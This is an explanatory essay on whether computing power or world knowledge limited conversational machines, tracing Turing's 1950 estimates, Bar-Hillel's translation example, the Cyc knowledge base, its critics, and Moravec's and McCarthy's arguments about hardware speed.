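# Computing power and knowledge as limits on conversational machines

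## What would a machine need in order to converse like a person?

A conversational machine is a computer program that exchanges messages with people in ordinary language. Researchers have tried to build one since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, but for most of that time the programs conversed badly, and researchers disagreed about why. Some blamed the hardware, which carried out far fewer operations per second than they thought a brain does, so they had reason to wait for faster computers or to pay for them. Others blamed the programs' lack of knowledge. In their view, a program without everyday facts, such as that people dislike the cold or that a dead man does not answer letters, will fail to follow a conversation however fast it runs. This gave them reason to start writing down what people know.

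*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) set the goal and already contains estimates of both the computing power and the knowledge a machine would need. The British mathematician Alan Turing found the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to discuss, so he asked instead how well a machine could play a certain game.

### The imitation game and the forecast

In the first version of Turing's game, a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. As Jack Copeland notes in his introduction to Turing's paper, the man's success rate was therefore part of the scoring. Later in the paper, Turing gave the woman's part to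 a man. In the simpler arrangement that people now call a Turing test, a judge converses by text with a person, a machine or both, and must say which is the machine.

Much of the difficulty is that the judge may raise any subject. In Turing's sample questions, the judge asks for a sonnet, a chess move and a sum. Asked to add 34,957 to 70,764, Turing's imagined witness waits half a minute and gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred, because an instant and perfect reply would look mechanical. In a longer example, an examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well in Shakespeare's line comparing someone to a summer's day. The witness replies that nobody wants that comparison. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick, the jolly hero of Dickens's novel, would not mind it. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one. These replies depend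 far more on knowing about winter, Christmas and flattery than on knowing the sonnet.

Turing expected that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ (a billion) binary digits could be programmed to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Guessing at random would be right half the time, so an interrogator could still identify a machine at this level in most games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that the 70 percent and the five minutes are part of Turing's forecast, not of the test itself, which anyone can make longer or stricter. Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that, in a 1952 radio broadcast, Turing predicted it would take "at least 100 years" for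 a machine to stand any chance with no questions barred. The two forecasts do not conflict, because they concern tests of very different difficulty. Language models reached the easier standard only in the 2020s, in some experiments.

### How Turing divided the problem

Behind the forecast lay separate estimates for storage, speed and programming.

Turing measured storage by taking the base-two logarithm of the number of distinct states a machine can be in. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 binary digits, or bits. The Manchester computer he worked on had about 165,000, so his figure of 10⁹ was some 6,000 times its capacity. He started from estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He leaned towards the low end, supposed that most of that capacity held visual memories, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, at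 least against a blind opponent. For comparison, he noted that the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* came to 2 × 10⁹ bits, twice what he allowed for the whole machine. He thought 10⁷ bits practicable with the techniques of 1950 and expected engineers to supply the rest.

Turing worried even less about speed. Machine parts comparable to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He took this as a margin of safety and thought the machines probably did not need to become faster. The argument is weak because it compares one component with one nerve cell and leaves out how many nerve cells work at once. Decades later, the roboticist Hans Moravec used that kind of count and reached a much less comfortable figure. The argument also depends on somebody finding a good program, since a machine fast enough for one method can be far too slow for another. In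 the 1952 broadcast, the mathematician Max Newman remarked that the Manchester machine could work out perfect chess by examining every possible game if given thousands of millions of years, and Turing agreed that the real technical difficulty lay in the time.

That left the program, which he considered the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day himself, and he worked out what it would take to fill the store at that rate:

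60 workers × 1,000 digits a day × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

Sixty people could just write the program in fifty years, by Turing's estimate, if they took no holidays and "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". With 250 working days a year, they would fall short by a quarter. One person would need some 3,000 years. Turing wanted a faster method.

In a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing was more candid than he had been a year earlier about how much was missing. He compared the programmer to someone stranded on a desert island, trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars. The writer cannot get enough paper, and would not know what to write if he could. The shortage of paper represents a shortage of storage, which Turing called a technical or financial matter. Not knowing what to write was the more fundamental problem.

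### The child machine

Turing proposed that the machine acquire most of its program through teaching. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. A programmer could therefore write a program that simulates a child's mind and teach it the rest. Turing hoped that a newborn's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the part written by hand would be small. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could choose the next change to address it.

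Turing also saw a limit on teaching such a machine only by rewards and punishments, since the pupil could take in at most one bit of information from each signal. At one signal a second for sixteen hours a day, filling 10⁹ bits would take about 48 years, no quicker than the sixty programmers. To convey information faster, Turing proposed giving instructions in a symbolic language. He left open how much the machine should contain at the start. It might be nearly blank, or it might have a complete system of logical inference built in, with its store largely taken up by definitions and propositions. Researchers later spent decades on each of these designs. Turing added that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the pupil, and much the same is true of engineers and the systems they train today. In his own experiments, he taught a child machine "a few things", but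 he thought his method too unorthodox to count as a success.

### Counting the resources

*Computing power* is the number of elementary operations a machine can carry out, per second or in total. Adding up a million numbers takes about a million operations, so a computer that executes one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) needs roughly a second. *Storage* is how much information the machine can hold. Turing's 10⁹ bits would hold 125 million characters at eight bits per character, which is common today. *World knowledge* means the facts and everyday expectations that speakers assume their listeners already have, such as what a typical winter's day is like.

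Present-day conversational systems are built around a *language model*, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which the model assigns 44 percent to "all", 33 percent to "the", 15 percent to "your" and 8 percent to "that". To write text, the program picks one of these according to its probability, adds it to the end and repeats the procedure. It answers questions in the same way. After the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles", to "Darwin". World knowledge and skill at prediction are hard to tell apart here, because predicting the word requires the fact.

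The pieces of text are called *tokens*, and are usually words or parts of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, but the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein breaks into 27 tokens, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia). A *parameter* is a number that training adjusts. A straight line fitted to points on a graph has two parameters, its slope and its height. Llama 3.1 405B, one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, has 405 billion parameters, which its makers set by training it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

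*Prediction error* is the average surprise of a language model at the next token of real text. The surprise at a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given it:

surprise in bits = −log₂(probability)

If the text above continues with "all", the surprise is −log₂(0.44), or about 1.2 bits. If it continues with "that", the surprise is about 3.6 bits. The prediction error is the average surprise per token over a long text. *Perplexity* is two raised to the power of this error, so an error of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, which is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Since models cut text into tokens differently, developers often divide the total surprise by the number of bytes (units of eight bits) in the text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses this measure to compare three models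 on text held out of training. The newest had the lowest error on every set, although it uses far fewer parameters than the largest of the three.

### Learning and replying

A machine that learns needs computing power twice, once to learn and again every time it replies, and the amounts differ enormously. The model that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes under the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. To handle one token, each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). Learning from a token costs about three times as much, because the machine must also work out how to adjust each parameter. These rules of thumb leave out some costs, above all those of very long texts, but they give the scale:

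- learning: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP
- one reply of 500 tokens: 2 × 49 billion × 500 ≈ 5 × 10¹³ FLOP

The amount of computation in the first figure would be enough to produce about 200 billion such replies. A computer that is fast enough to converse can therefore be far too slow to learn how. Turing's remarks on speed concern a machine that already has its program. His only estimate of the work needed to teach it was that one could assume, as a first approximation, about the same amount as for a human child.

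Developers can also use more computing power in training to reduce the amount needed each time somebody uses the model. Jurafsky and Martin explain that developers often do this by choosing a smaller model and training it for longer on more text.

### What it means to call a resource the bottleneck

A resource is the *bottleneck* if increasing it alone would improve the result most. In principle, one could find the bottleneck by doubling computing power, knowledge and method one at a time and comparing the gains. But there is no unit for methods, and "twice the world knowledge" has no obvious meaning unless one counts something like pages of text. Testing one resource at a time could also show no gain from either of two resources that are needed together. In Turing's desert island example, writing a treatise takes both paper and knowledge.

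The answer can also depend on the task. DeepSeek built a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters and nearly as much training text as the Pro version. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that when the smaller model was allowed to work longer before answering, it achieved comparable results on reasoning tests but still did worse on tests of knowledge, which the company's engineers attribute to its having fewer parameters. More computation while answering helped with reasoning but could not supply facts the model lacked. The comparison is the company's own, and it does not fully isolate the effect of parameter count, because by the rule of thumb above, the larger model also had about four times as much computation in training.

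There are few good historical comparisons. One of the better ones comes from the computer scientist Jim Gray, who checked Turing's forecast in *What Next?* (1999), just before it fell due. The typical computer by then had the storage Turing had asked for, but programs were still, in Gray's judgment, a long way from passing the test, so storage had not been the only thing missing. The episode doesn't settle what else was missing, and both camps could have cited Gray. He put the brain at about 100 trillion operations per second, some thirty times the largest computers of the day, so by his figures machines were still too slow. But he also thought that researchers were missing something "very fundamental", and that the software and databases of the time were not on course to pass within a decade.

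When programs did improve, computing power, the supply of online text and the methods had all improved together. Gray reckoned that the computing a given sum could buy had doubled every year since 1985, and most of the scientific literature of the preceding fifteen years had gone online. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the contributions of computation and methods statistically, using more than 200 published measurements of prediction error from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of error had halved about every 8 months, though anything from 5 to 14 months was plausible. They also found that growth in computation had contributed more than better methods had.

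A later analysis, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), questions whether credit for progress can be divided between computing power and methods at all. The computation used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the paper argues that much of the measured progress in methods may follow from that growth rather than from new inventions. The estimated rate of progress also varied dramatically with the reference point. If this is right, a method's value depends on the amount of computing power used to run it, and a division of credit calculated for one amount may not hold for another.

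## Why did many researchers think missing knowledge was the obstacle, and what did Cyc show?

Estimating statistically what drives progress requires comparing many models, and for most of this history there were hardly any. Researchers who thought machines lacked knowledge instead used individual sentences as evidence. They chose a sentence that any reader understands at once, worked out which facts about the world the reader had relied on, and pointed out that no program had those facts.

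### The box in the pen

The best-known example comes from machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short story about a boy who finds his toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into French has to choose, because *plume* covers only the first. Readers choose the playpen without thinking, since they know that a toy box fits into a playpen and not into a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to make this choice, except by some trick that would fail on the next example.

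Bar-Hillel was answering Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that enough of the words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning. Bar-Hillel objected that this works only for intelligent readers, because the words around "pen" do not give the size of anything. He noted that "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words but use "pen" in different senses. He thought more memory would not help either, even if the machine could take in a whole book at a time.

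Colleagues asked why researchers could not simply give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might do the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for how, so his objection was about inference as much as about facts.

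He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. He concluded only that machine translation needs a human editor. But a conversational machine has no editor, and the interrogator in Turing's game can deliberately look for such sentences.

### Knowledge or power

By the 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had turned such examples into a general position. Goldstein and Papert contrast two strategies in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, using terms that Seymour Papert had worked out with Marvin Minsky. The power strategy is to increase computational power in general. This includes better all-purpose methods of search and deduction as well as new kinds of computers, so "power" here covers more than hardware. The knowledge strategy is to find better ways to express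 and use particular facts.

Ira Goldstein and Papert's own example was "John tickled the girl with the feather". Most people take the feather to be what John tickled her with. In "John tickled the girl with the funny nose", which has the same grammar, even a five-year-old knows the nose is the girl's. A program could hold a description of tickling, called a frame, with places for the person who tickles, the person tickled and the instrument. The frame would also record that feathers are typical instruments and dumbbells are not. A second frame, for girls, would include a nose as a possible part of a girl's description, so both frames would support the same reading. The feather sentence also changes meaning if an earlier sentence has mentioned girls in strange hats, one of which has a large feather.

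Goldstein and Papert had two reasons for focusing on knowledge. The first was a decade of disappointing programs, among which those that relied on uniform search had proved hopelessly inefficient on complex problems involving many facts. This is partly an argument about computation, because a program that can identify the relevant facts has less to search.

Their second reason came from the psychology of Jean Piaget. They argued that a young child already has the biological equipment for intelligence and becomes more intelligent by acquiring knowledge, so the fundamental difficulty for machines was not hardware either. This doesn't follow, because a computer of the 1970s may have been far weaker than a child's brain. Goldstein and Papert wanted some improvement in speed and memory, mainly for vision and speech, but they didn't estimate how much a conversation would require.

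### The Knowledge Principle

In the same years, other researchers were building *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from specialists such as doctors. These often did well within their specialty but failed badly just outside it, a problem that Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, called brittleness. They also identified a second problem, the labour needed to put knowledge in. They thought both problems arose because expert systems lacked the general knowledge that specialists fall back on when their expertise runs out. This includes things too obvious for an encyclopedia to mention, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once.

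Douglas Lenat, who led the work, soon restated the idea with Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) presented it as one of the main findings of artificial intelligence to date. According to their *Knowledge Principle*, a program must know a great deal about the world in which it works to do a complex task well. According to their *Breadth Hypothesis*, a program in an unexpected situation must also be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. Lenat and colleagues had already given an example of such an analogy, in which a doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy army and borrow military advice, such as to contain it.

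As stated, the principle is hard to test because "a great deal" does not specify how much knowledge a program needs. If a program fails, one can always say that it did not yet know enough.

### Lenat's argument of 1989

In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) attributed the limits of his earlier program, Eurisko, to a lack of knowledge. Eurisko devised its own rules of thumb and tried them out on tasks ranging from mathematics to designing fleets for a war game. It made interesting discoveries for a while and then ran out of them. Lenat argued that learning takes place at the edge of what one already knows, mostly by comparing new things to familiar ones, so a program that knows very little has little to compare with and learns very slowly. He estimated that Eurisko knew about 10⁴ things and a six-year-old child about 10⁹.

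He did not explain how he had counted. A six-year-old has been awake for about 100 million seconds, so the child would have had to learn about ten things every second. The figure is believable only if it includes much that the child had at birth or could work out when asked. Still, the argument holds as long as the gap is enormous, which is hard to dispute.

Lenat saw two ways to close the gap. One was to give a machine a newborn's instincts, senses and body and let it grow up, much as Turing had proposed for his child machine. The other, which Lenat chose, was to "prime the pump" by writing into one huge knowledge base the tens of millions of facts and rules of thumb that everybody knows. (A *knowledge base* is a store of facts and rules in a formal language, from which a program can draw inferences.) The machine could then learn as pupils do, from graded readings and a teacher who helps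 with the hard parts. By his figures, what people wrote by hand would come to a few percent of what a child knows, and the machine would have to get the rest by reading.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave two reasons for not having Cyc learn by reading from the start. The first was that a machine has to know things before it can read. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat maintained that word statistics could not settle such cases, and he made the same point with Bar-Hillel's example of the box and the pen. The second reason was that nobody writes down the most basic facts. For example, cutting a lump of peanut butter in half makes two lumps of peanut butter, but cutting a table in half does not make two tables, and you cannot remember events that have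 not happened yet. Even children's encyclopedias leave such facts out, and telling them to an adult would be confusing or insulting.

### An assertion and an inference

Lenat and his colleague Mary Shepherd had begun the work in late 1984 at MCC, a research company in Austin, Texas. They called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia". Its staff, whom Lenat called ontologists, wrote each fact as an assertion in a logical language. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give this one as an example:

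∀x ∀y: (is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)

In words, if x is a person and the parent of y, then x loves y. Suppose that a person sees their daughter take her first step, and somebody asks whether that person is smiling. The description of the scene does not say. Cyc can answer with the help of five further assertions:

- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
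- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
- People smile when something makes them happy.

The first of these and the assertion about parents imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this child. The person sees her walk, knows that she has accomplished something, is happy and smiles. The program works backwards. It assumes that the person is not smiling, combines assertions two at a time, and stops when it reaches a contradiction. Anyone who asks why the program concluded that the person is smiling can read the whole chain of reasoning.

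Every assertion in the chain is true only by default, since some parents, for instance, do not love their children. The result is therefore a strong argument, not a proof. Whether an assertion holds can also depend on the situation, so Lenat and his staff attached each assertion in Cyc to one or more contexts. People can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, for example, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness they can see neither.

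The method partly answers Bar-Hillel's objection that people know infinitely many facts. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations in 1995. It would have taken about a million assertions to state separately for each pair, such as surgeons and masons, that people in one occupation are rarely in the other. The ontologists instead wrote one general assertion and a thousand of the form "Surgeons are doctors". Lenat and Marcus say that an ordinary laptop running Cyc can answer almost instantly how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had, although nobody entered that fact.

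Computing power also limited Cyc, although its founder, Lenat, had thought the difficulty was missing knowledge. Cyc's language could express almost anything people say, but a general procedure for drawing conclusions in such a language is extremely slow. Cyc's programmers therefore added specialised procedures, each fast on one kind of problem, such as working out that Austin is in the Milky Way. There were 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat admitted in a footnote that the general procedure had failed to finish in time on over a million queries in a row, and that his team had quietly switched it off about a decade earlier.

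### Forecasts and results

In 1989, Cyc held about half a million entries. Lenat expected ten times as many by the middle of 1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. Around then he expected a crossover, after which it would be more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly by itself from online texts than to keep typing in entries. He was encouraged that each new fact already took less work to enter than the one before. He jokingly answered the question in his title with "September 1, 1994", because the project had begun in September 1984 and he expected the crossover ten years later.

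That date passed, and in November 1995 Lenat reported about a million hand-written assertions, 100,000 concepts and 100 person-years of work. The project had not yet reached the crossover, but he wrote that it was moving towards the point at which it could support learning and the understanding of language, and that he had very high hopes for both over the next ten years.

| Date | Entries forecast in 1989 | Entries reported | Person-years so far |
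|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | | 0.5 million | |
| mid-1990 | 5 million | | |
| end of 1994 | 50 million | 1 million (1995) | 100 |
| 2023 | | tens of millions | 2,000 |

These counts are not strictly comparable, because the team moved to a more expressive language and rebuilt much of the system between 1989 and 1995. Lenat also called the number of assertions a red herring, since one general rule can replace a million particular ones. But differences in how the knowledge was encoded and counted can't explain a fiftyfold shortfall.

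The fullest account of what followed is *Cyc*, a 2025 essay by Yuxi Liu, a critic of the project. Liu describes it as a failure after forty years, 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. On Cyc's own side, Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years, which matches their statement that the project employed fifty people for four decades, and they put the knowledge base at tens of millions of assertions. The 200 million dollars is Liu's figure and does not appear in Lenat's 1989 and 1995 papers, but it is believable because it works out to 100,000 dollars per person-year.

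Judging by these totals, entering facts became only somewhat easier. By 1995 the team had written about 10,000 assertions per person-year. If Cyc had 30 million assertions by 2023, the rate since 1995 had been about 15,000. That is a 50% improvement in nearly thirty years, even with better software and whatever Cyc contributed to its own growth. Lenat had planned for explosive growth. At the later rate, fifty people would take some 1,300 years to write the 10⁹ things he credited a six-year-old with knowing. The company could not have solved the problem by hiring, because larger teams generally got less done in total.

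Cyc did find customers. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a company called Lucid was using it with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get candidates with the reasoning behind each choice. But staff first had to add new information to the knowledge base and build a new interface. This resembles building an expert system, a task that a broad foundation of common sense was supposed to make much easier.

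### Critics and a defender

Long before these results, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith reviewed Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He complained that they went straight from the broad intuition that intelligence takes a lot of knowledge to a particular design, a store of explicit statements, and skipped the hard questions in between. Does the meaning of a statement depend on who uses it, where and for what? Can separate statements capture everything that people know? Can a system know much about a world in which it does nothing? Cyc's contexts address part of the first question, though somebody has to write the contexts too.

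In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc on his blog, Overcoming Bias, against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky admired Lenat's earlier program, Eurisko, but thought Lenat had since been "wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko should take seriously the lesson Lenat had drawn from it. As Hanson understood that lesson, researchers overrate the design of their systems, which learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He quoted a 1993 statement in which Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha gave Cyc's central assumption as "Content being the bottleneck". Hanson granted that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense and gave little cause for optimism about human-level machines anytime soon. But he argued that no other source matched it in size, scope and integration, and that other serious projects should want to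 import it if knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought.

Readers of Overcoming Bias pointed out that none had. One of them, Marcello, argued that Cyc's strings of symbols lose their value as knowledge when no system can use them, much as a dollar bill does among people who have never seen money. He also noted that hundreds of books of Go problems could help a motivated reader become a strong amateur, but at the time no program played at that level. He took this to show that collecting the information was the easy part. Yudkowsky added that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc.

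In the same discussion, Hanson predicted that machines that could use Cyc would be feasible well before machines that could use ordinary writing, because Cyc is more structured and easier to parse. Another participant asked, apparently in disbelief, whether anyone expected a machine to ignore curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web.

That is more or less what happened. Language models learned from ordinary text, and their makers did not have to wait for a system that could use Cyc. Hanson was right that Cyc is easier to parse, but quantity mattered more. If each of Cyc's 30 million assertions takes 20 tokens, they total 600 million tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B learned from 25,000 times as many. Much of that text is repetitive or false, and none of it went through the checks that Cyc's ontologists made, but nobody had to write it specially for training.

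### What the failure counts against

The way Lenat's own staff worked suggests why he was wrong to think that reading would not supply common sense. He had good reason to think so, since nobody writes the obvious down. But Lenat and Marcus explain that the ontologists found facts worth entering by searching random pieces of text for places where the writer had relied on the reader's knowledge. One example is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Here "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is replaced with "roof", it refers to the barn. From this pair an ontologist would extract that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The sentences do not state these facts, but people would not have written them if the facts were otherwise. A program that learns to predict text gets evidence from the same kinds of places, but from vastly more of them and without an ontologist.

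Cyc's record is therefore strong evidence against supplying knowledge by having people enter it by hand as statements of logic. It is weaker evidence against the threshold Lenat proposed, because he expected the crossover at 50 million assertions and Cyc had reached only 30 million. Still, the work per assertion should have been falling steeply by that point, and it had fallen by only about a third, so stopping early is a weak defence of the threshold.

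Cyc is also a poor test of which part was at fault. Too few facts, the wrong notation or slow inference could each have produced much the same result, and no version with the same facts and a different form of inference existed for comparison. Lenat and Feigenbaum had urged researchers to test their ideas experimentally on large problems, but Guha and Lenat later described Cyc as engineering, not as an experiment to test a hypothesis. Liu adds that the company's secrecy and isolation made the lack of evidence worse.

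None of this refutes Bar-Hillel's example. Reading "The box was in the pen" correctly still requires knowing the sizes of the objects, and a machine that does not know them will make mistakes in conversation however fast it runs. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) is an obituary by Stephen Wolfram, whose own company sells software for computing with facts. He wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat that artificial intelligence needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, but he left open how to encode and use it.

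### Lenat's last reply

Shortly before Lenat died in 2023, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of language models, wrote a response to the models' success. They accept that the models have uncanny abilities but object that training makes their answers plausible, not necessarily correct. When a doctor asked ChatGPT for the source of a claim, it cited a nonexistent article, with the names of a real journal and real researchers. It also gave Lenat and Marcus the answer that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They argue that a system with explicit knowledge can show each step of its reasoning and the origin of every fact it used, so a person can check the answer. They propose combining the two kinds of system so that each checks the other. A language model's claim would be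 suspect if no logical argument for it exists, as would a logical system's conclusion if it has hardly any parallel in what people have written.

An open chain of reasoning is an advantage where errors are serious, but an argument that people can check may still be wrong. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and they acknowledge that long chains of usually true steps can lead to errors. If each step holds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, all hundred hold together only 37 percent of the time. Cyc assigns such probabilities only where statistics exist, because Lenat thought people would otherwise make the numbers up. Instead, it compares arguments for and against a conclusion, which catches an error only if somebody has entered a fact that contradicts it.

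The cases in the 2023 paper also do not amount to a comparison. The failures come from chatbots of that year, now several generations old, and the successes were reported by Cyc's own makers. Testing the claim would require giving the same unseen questions to a language model, to Cyc and to the two together, and counting the errors. Two years after Lenat and Marcus's paper, Liu still saw no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence.

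## Why did others think computers were too slow?

While Goldstein and Papert were still recommending knowledge over computing power, Moravec (1976), a computer-vision researcher at Stanford University, came to the opposite conclusion. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, he argued that the computers in artificial-intelligence laboratories were about a million times too weak to match a human nervous system, and that this was a reason for the field's disappointing progress.

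Moravec compared developing intelligent programs on slow computers to early attempts at flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines found it "heartbreakingly difficult". With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly, and engineers learn most about wings once they have some poor aeroplanes to experiment with. Similarly, wasteful methods that might work take too long to run on a slow computer, so researchers have to look for an efficient one, which may not exist. On a faster computer, they could try the wasteful methods and improve the best of them. Moravec therefore thought speed mattered both for running an intelligent program and for discovering how to write one.

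### A million times too weak

Moravec got the figure of a million from two rough calculations, both for the PDP-10, the standard computer in these laboratories. For the first, he assumed that the visual part of the brain applies about a thousand simple operations, such as picking out edges, to every image, and that the eye delivers ten images of a million points each per second. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations per second. A carefully written program on the PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so the machine was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec lowered this to 100,000 because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of an image.

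For the second calculation, he counted how many different states a system can reach in a second, in bits. He credited the brain with 40 billion nerve cells, each able to start or stop firing a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. For the PDP-10 he arrived at no more than 10⁷. The ratio is 4 million, which he described as about a million. The comparison favors the brain because he reduced the computer's total to account for instruction sequences that lead to the same result, but made no such reduction for nerve cells.

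Moravec expected the gap to close within ten years. He estimated that $1,000 already bought a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, and that computing would become a thousand times cheaper by 1986. A million dollars would then buy the power of a million such machines, which he equated with a human brain. But by his own later figures, 1 MIPS, roughly the speed of a PDP-10, still cost $1,000 in 1990.

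### McCarthy's comments

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence and a professor at Stanford, responded within three weeks. In his *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted the essay's conclusions. He said that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times more powerful, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. But he thought that the computers of 1976 could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, with good enough programs. He granted that the shortest path might still include Moravec's million-fold increase. McCarthy thereby conceded a good part of Moravec's case, since Moravec had argued that speed would help researchers find the right program.

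McCarthy was less generous about Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions, which rely on sheer quantity of computation, were known for most problems in the field. He called it "simply false" and used Moravec's own numbers to argue against it. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 should have been able to process a picture fully in less than two days. The newer KL-10 model would have needed about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if he had a brute-force method for vision, he could have demonstrated it slowly. Moravec still repeated the statement two years later in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a revised version of the essay.

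McCarthy's challenge is a fair test of a finished method, but it is less fair to a researcher who is still looking for one. At two days per picture, trying a thousand possible methods on just one picture each would take more than five years.

McCarthy did not change his mind. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought that if a computer needed a great deal of computation to do a task as well as people, its programmers did not understand the task. His position is almost impossible to refute, because nobody can show that a sufficiently clever program does not exist. But memory is a difficulty for it. The PDP-10 that Moravec described had a main memory of 9.4 million bits, about a hundredth of what Turing had allowed for the imitation game. Disks could hold more,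 but the program would have had to keep fetching data from them.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec later moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked out his best-known estimate. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it unusually well, and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina reports edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second, and a program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

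- one image: 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions
- the retina: 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1,000 MIPS
- the brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10⁸ MIPS

The 100,000 in the last line is the brain's volume divided by the retina's. The result is about a hundred times Moravec's 1976 estimate. By the older estimate, the largest supercomputers of 1998, which ran at a few million MIPS, already matched a human brain.

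For memory, Moravec assumed that the brain stores one byte in each of its 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. That is 100 million megabytes, about 800,000 times Turing's allowance. He noticed that the brain would then have one megabyte for each MIPS, the same proportion as most computers, but this match depends on his guess of one byte per synapse.

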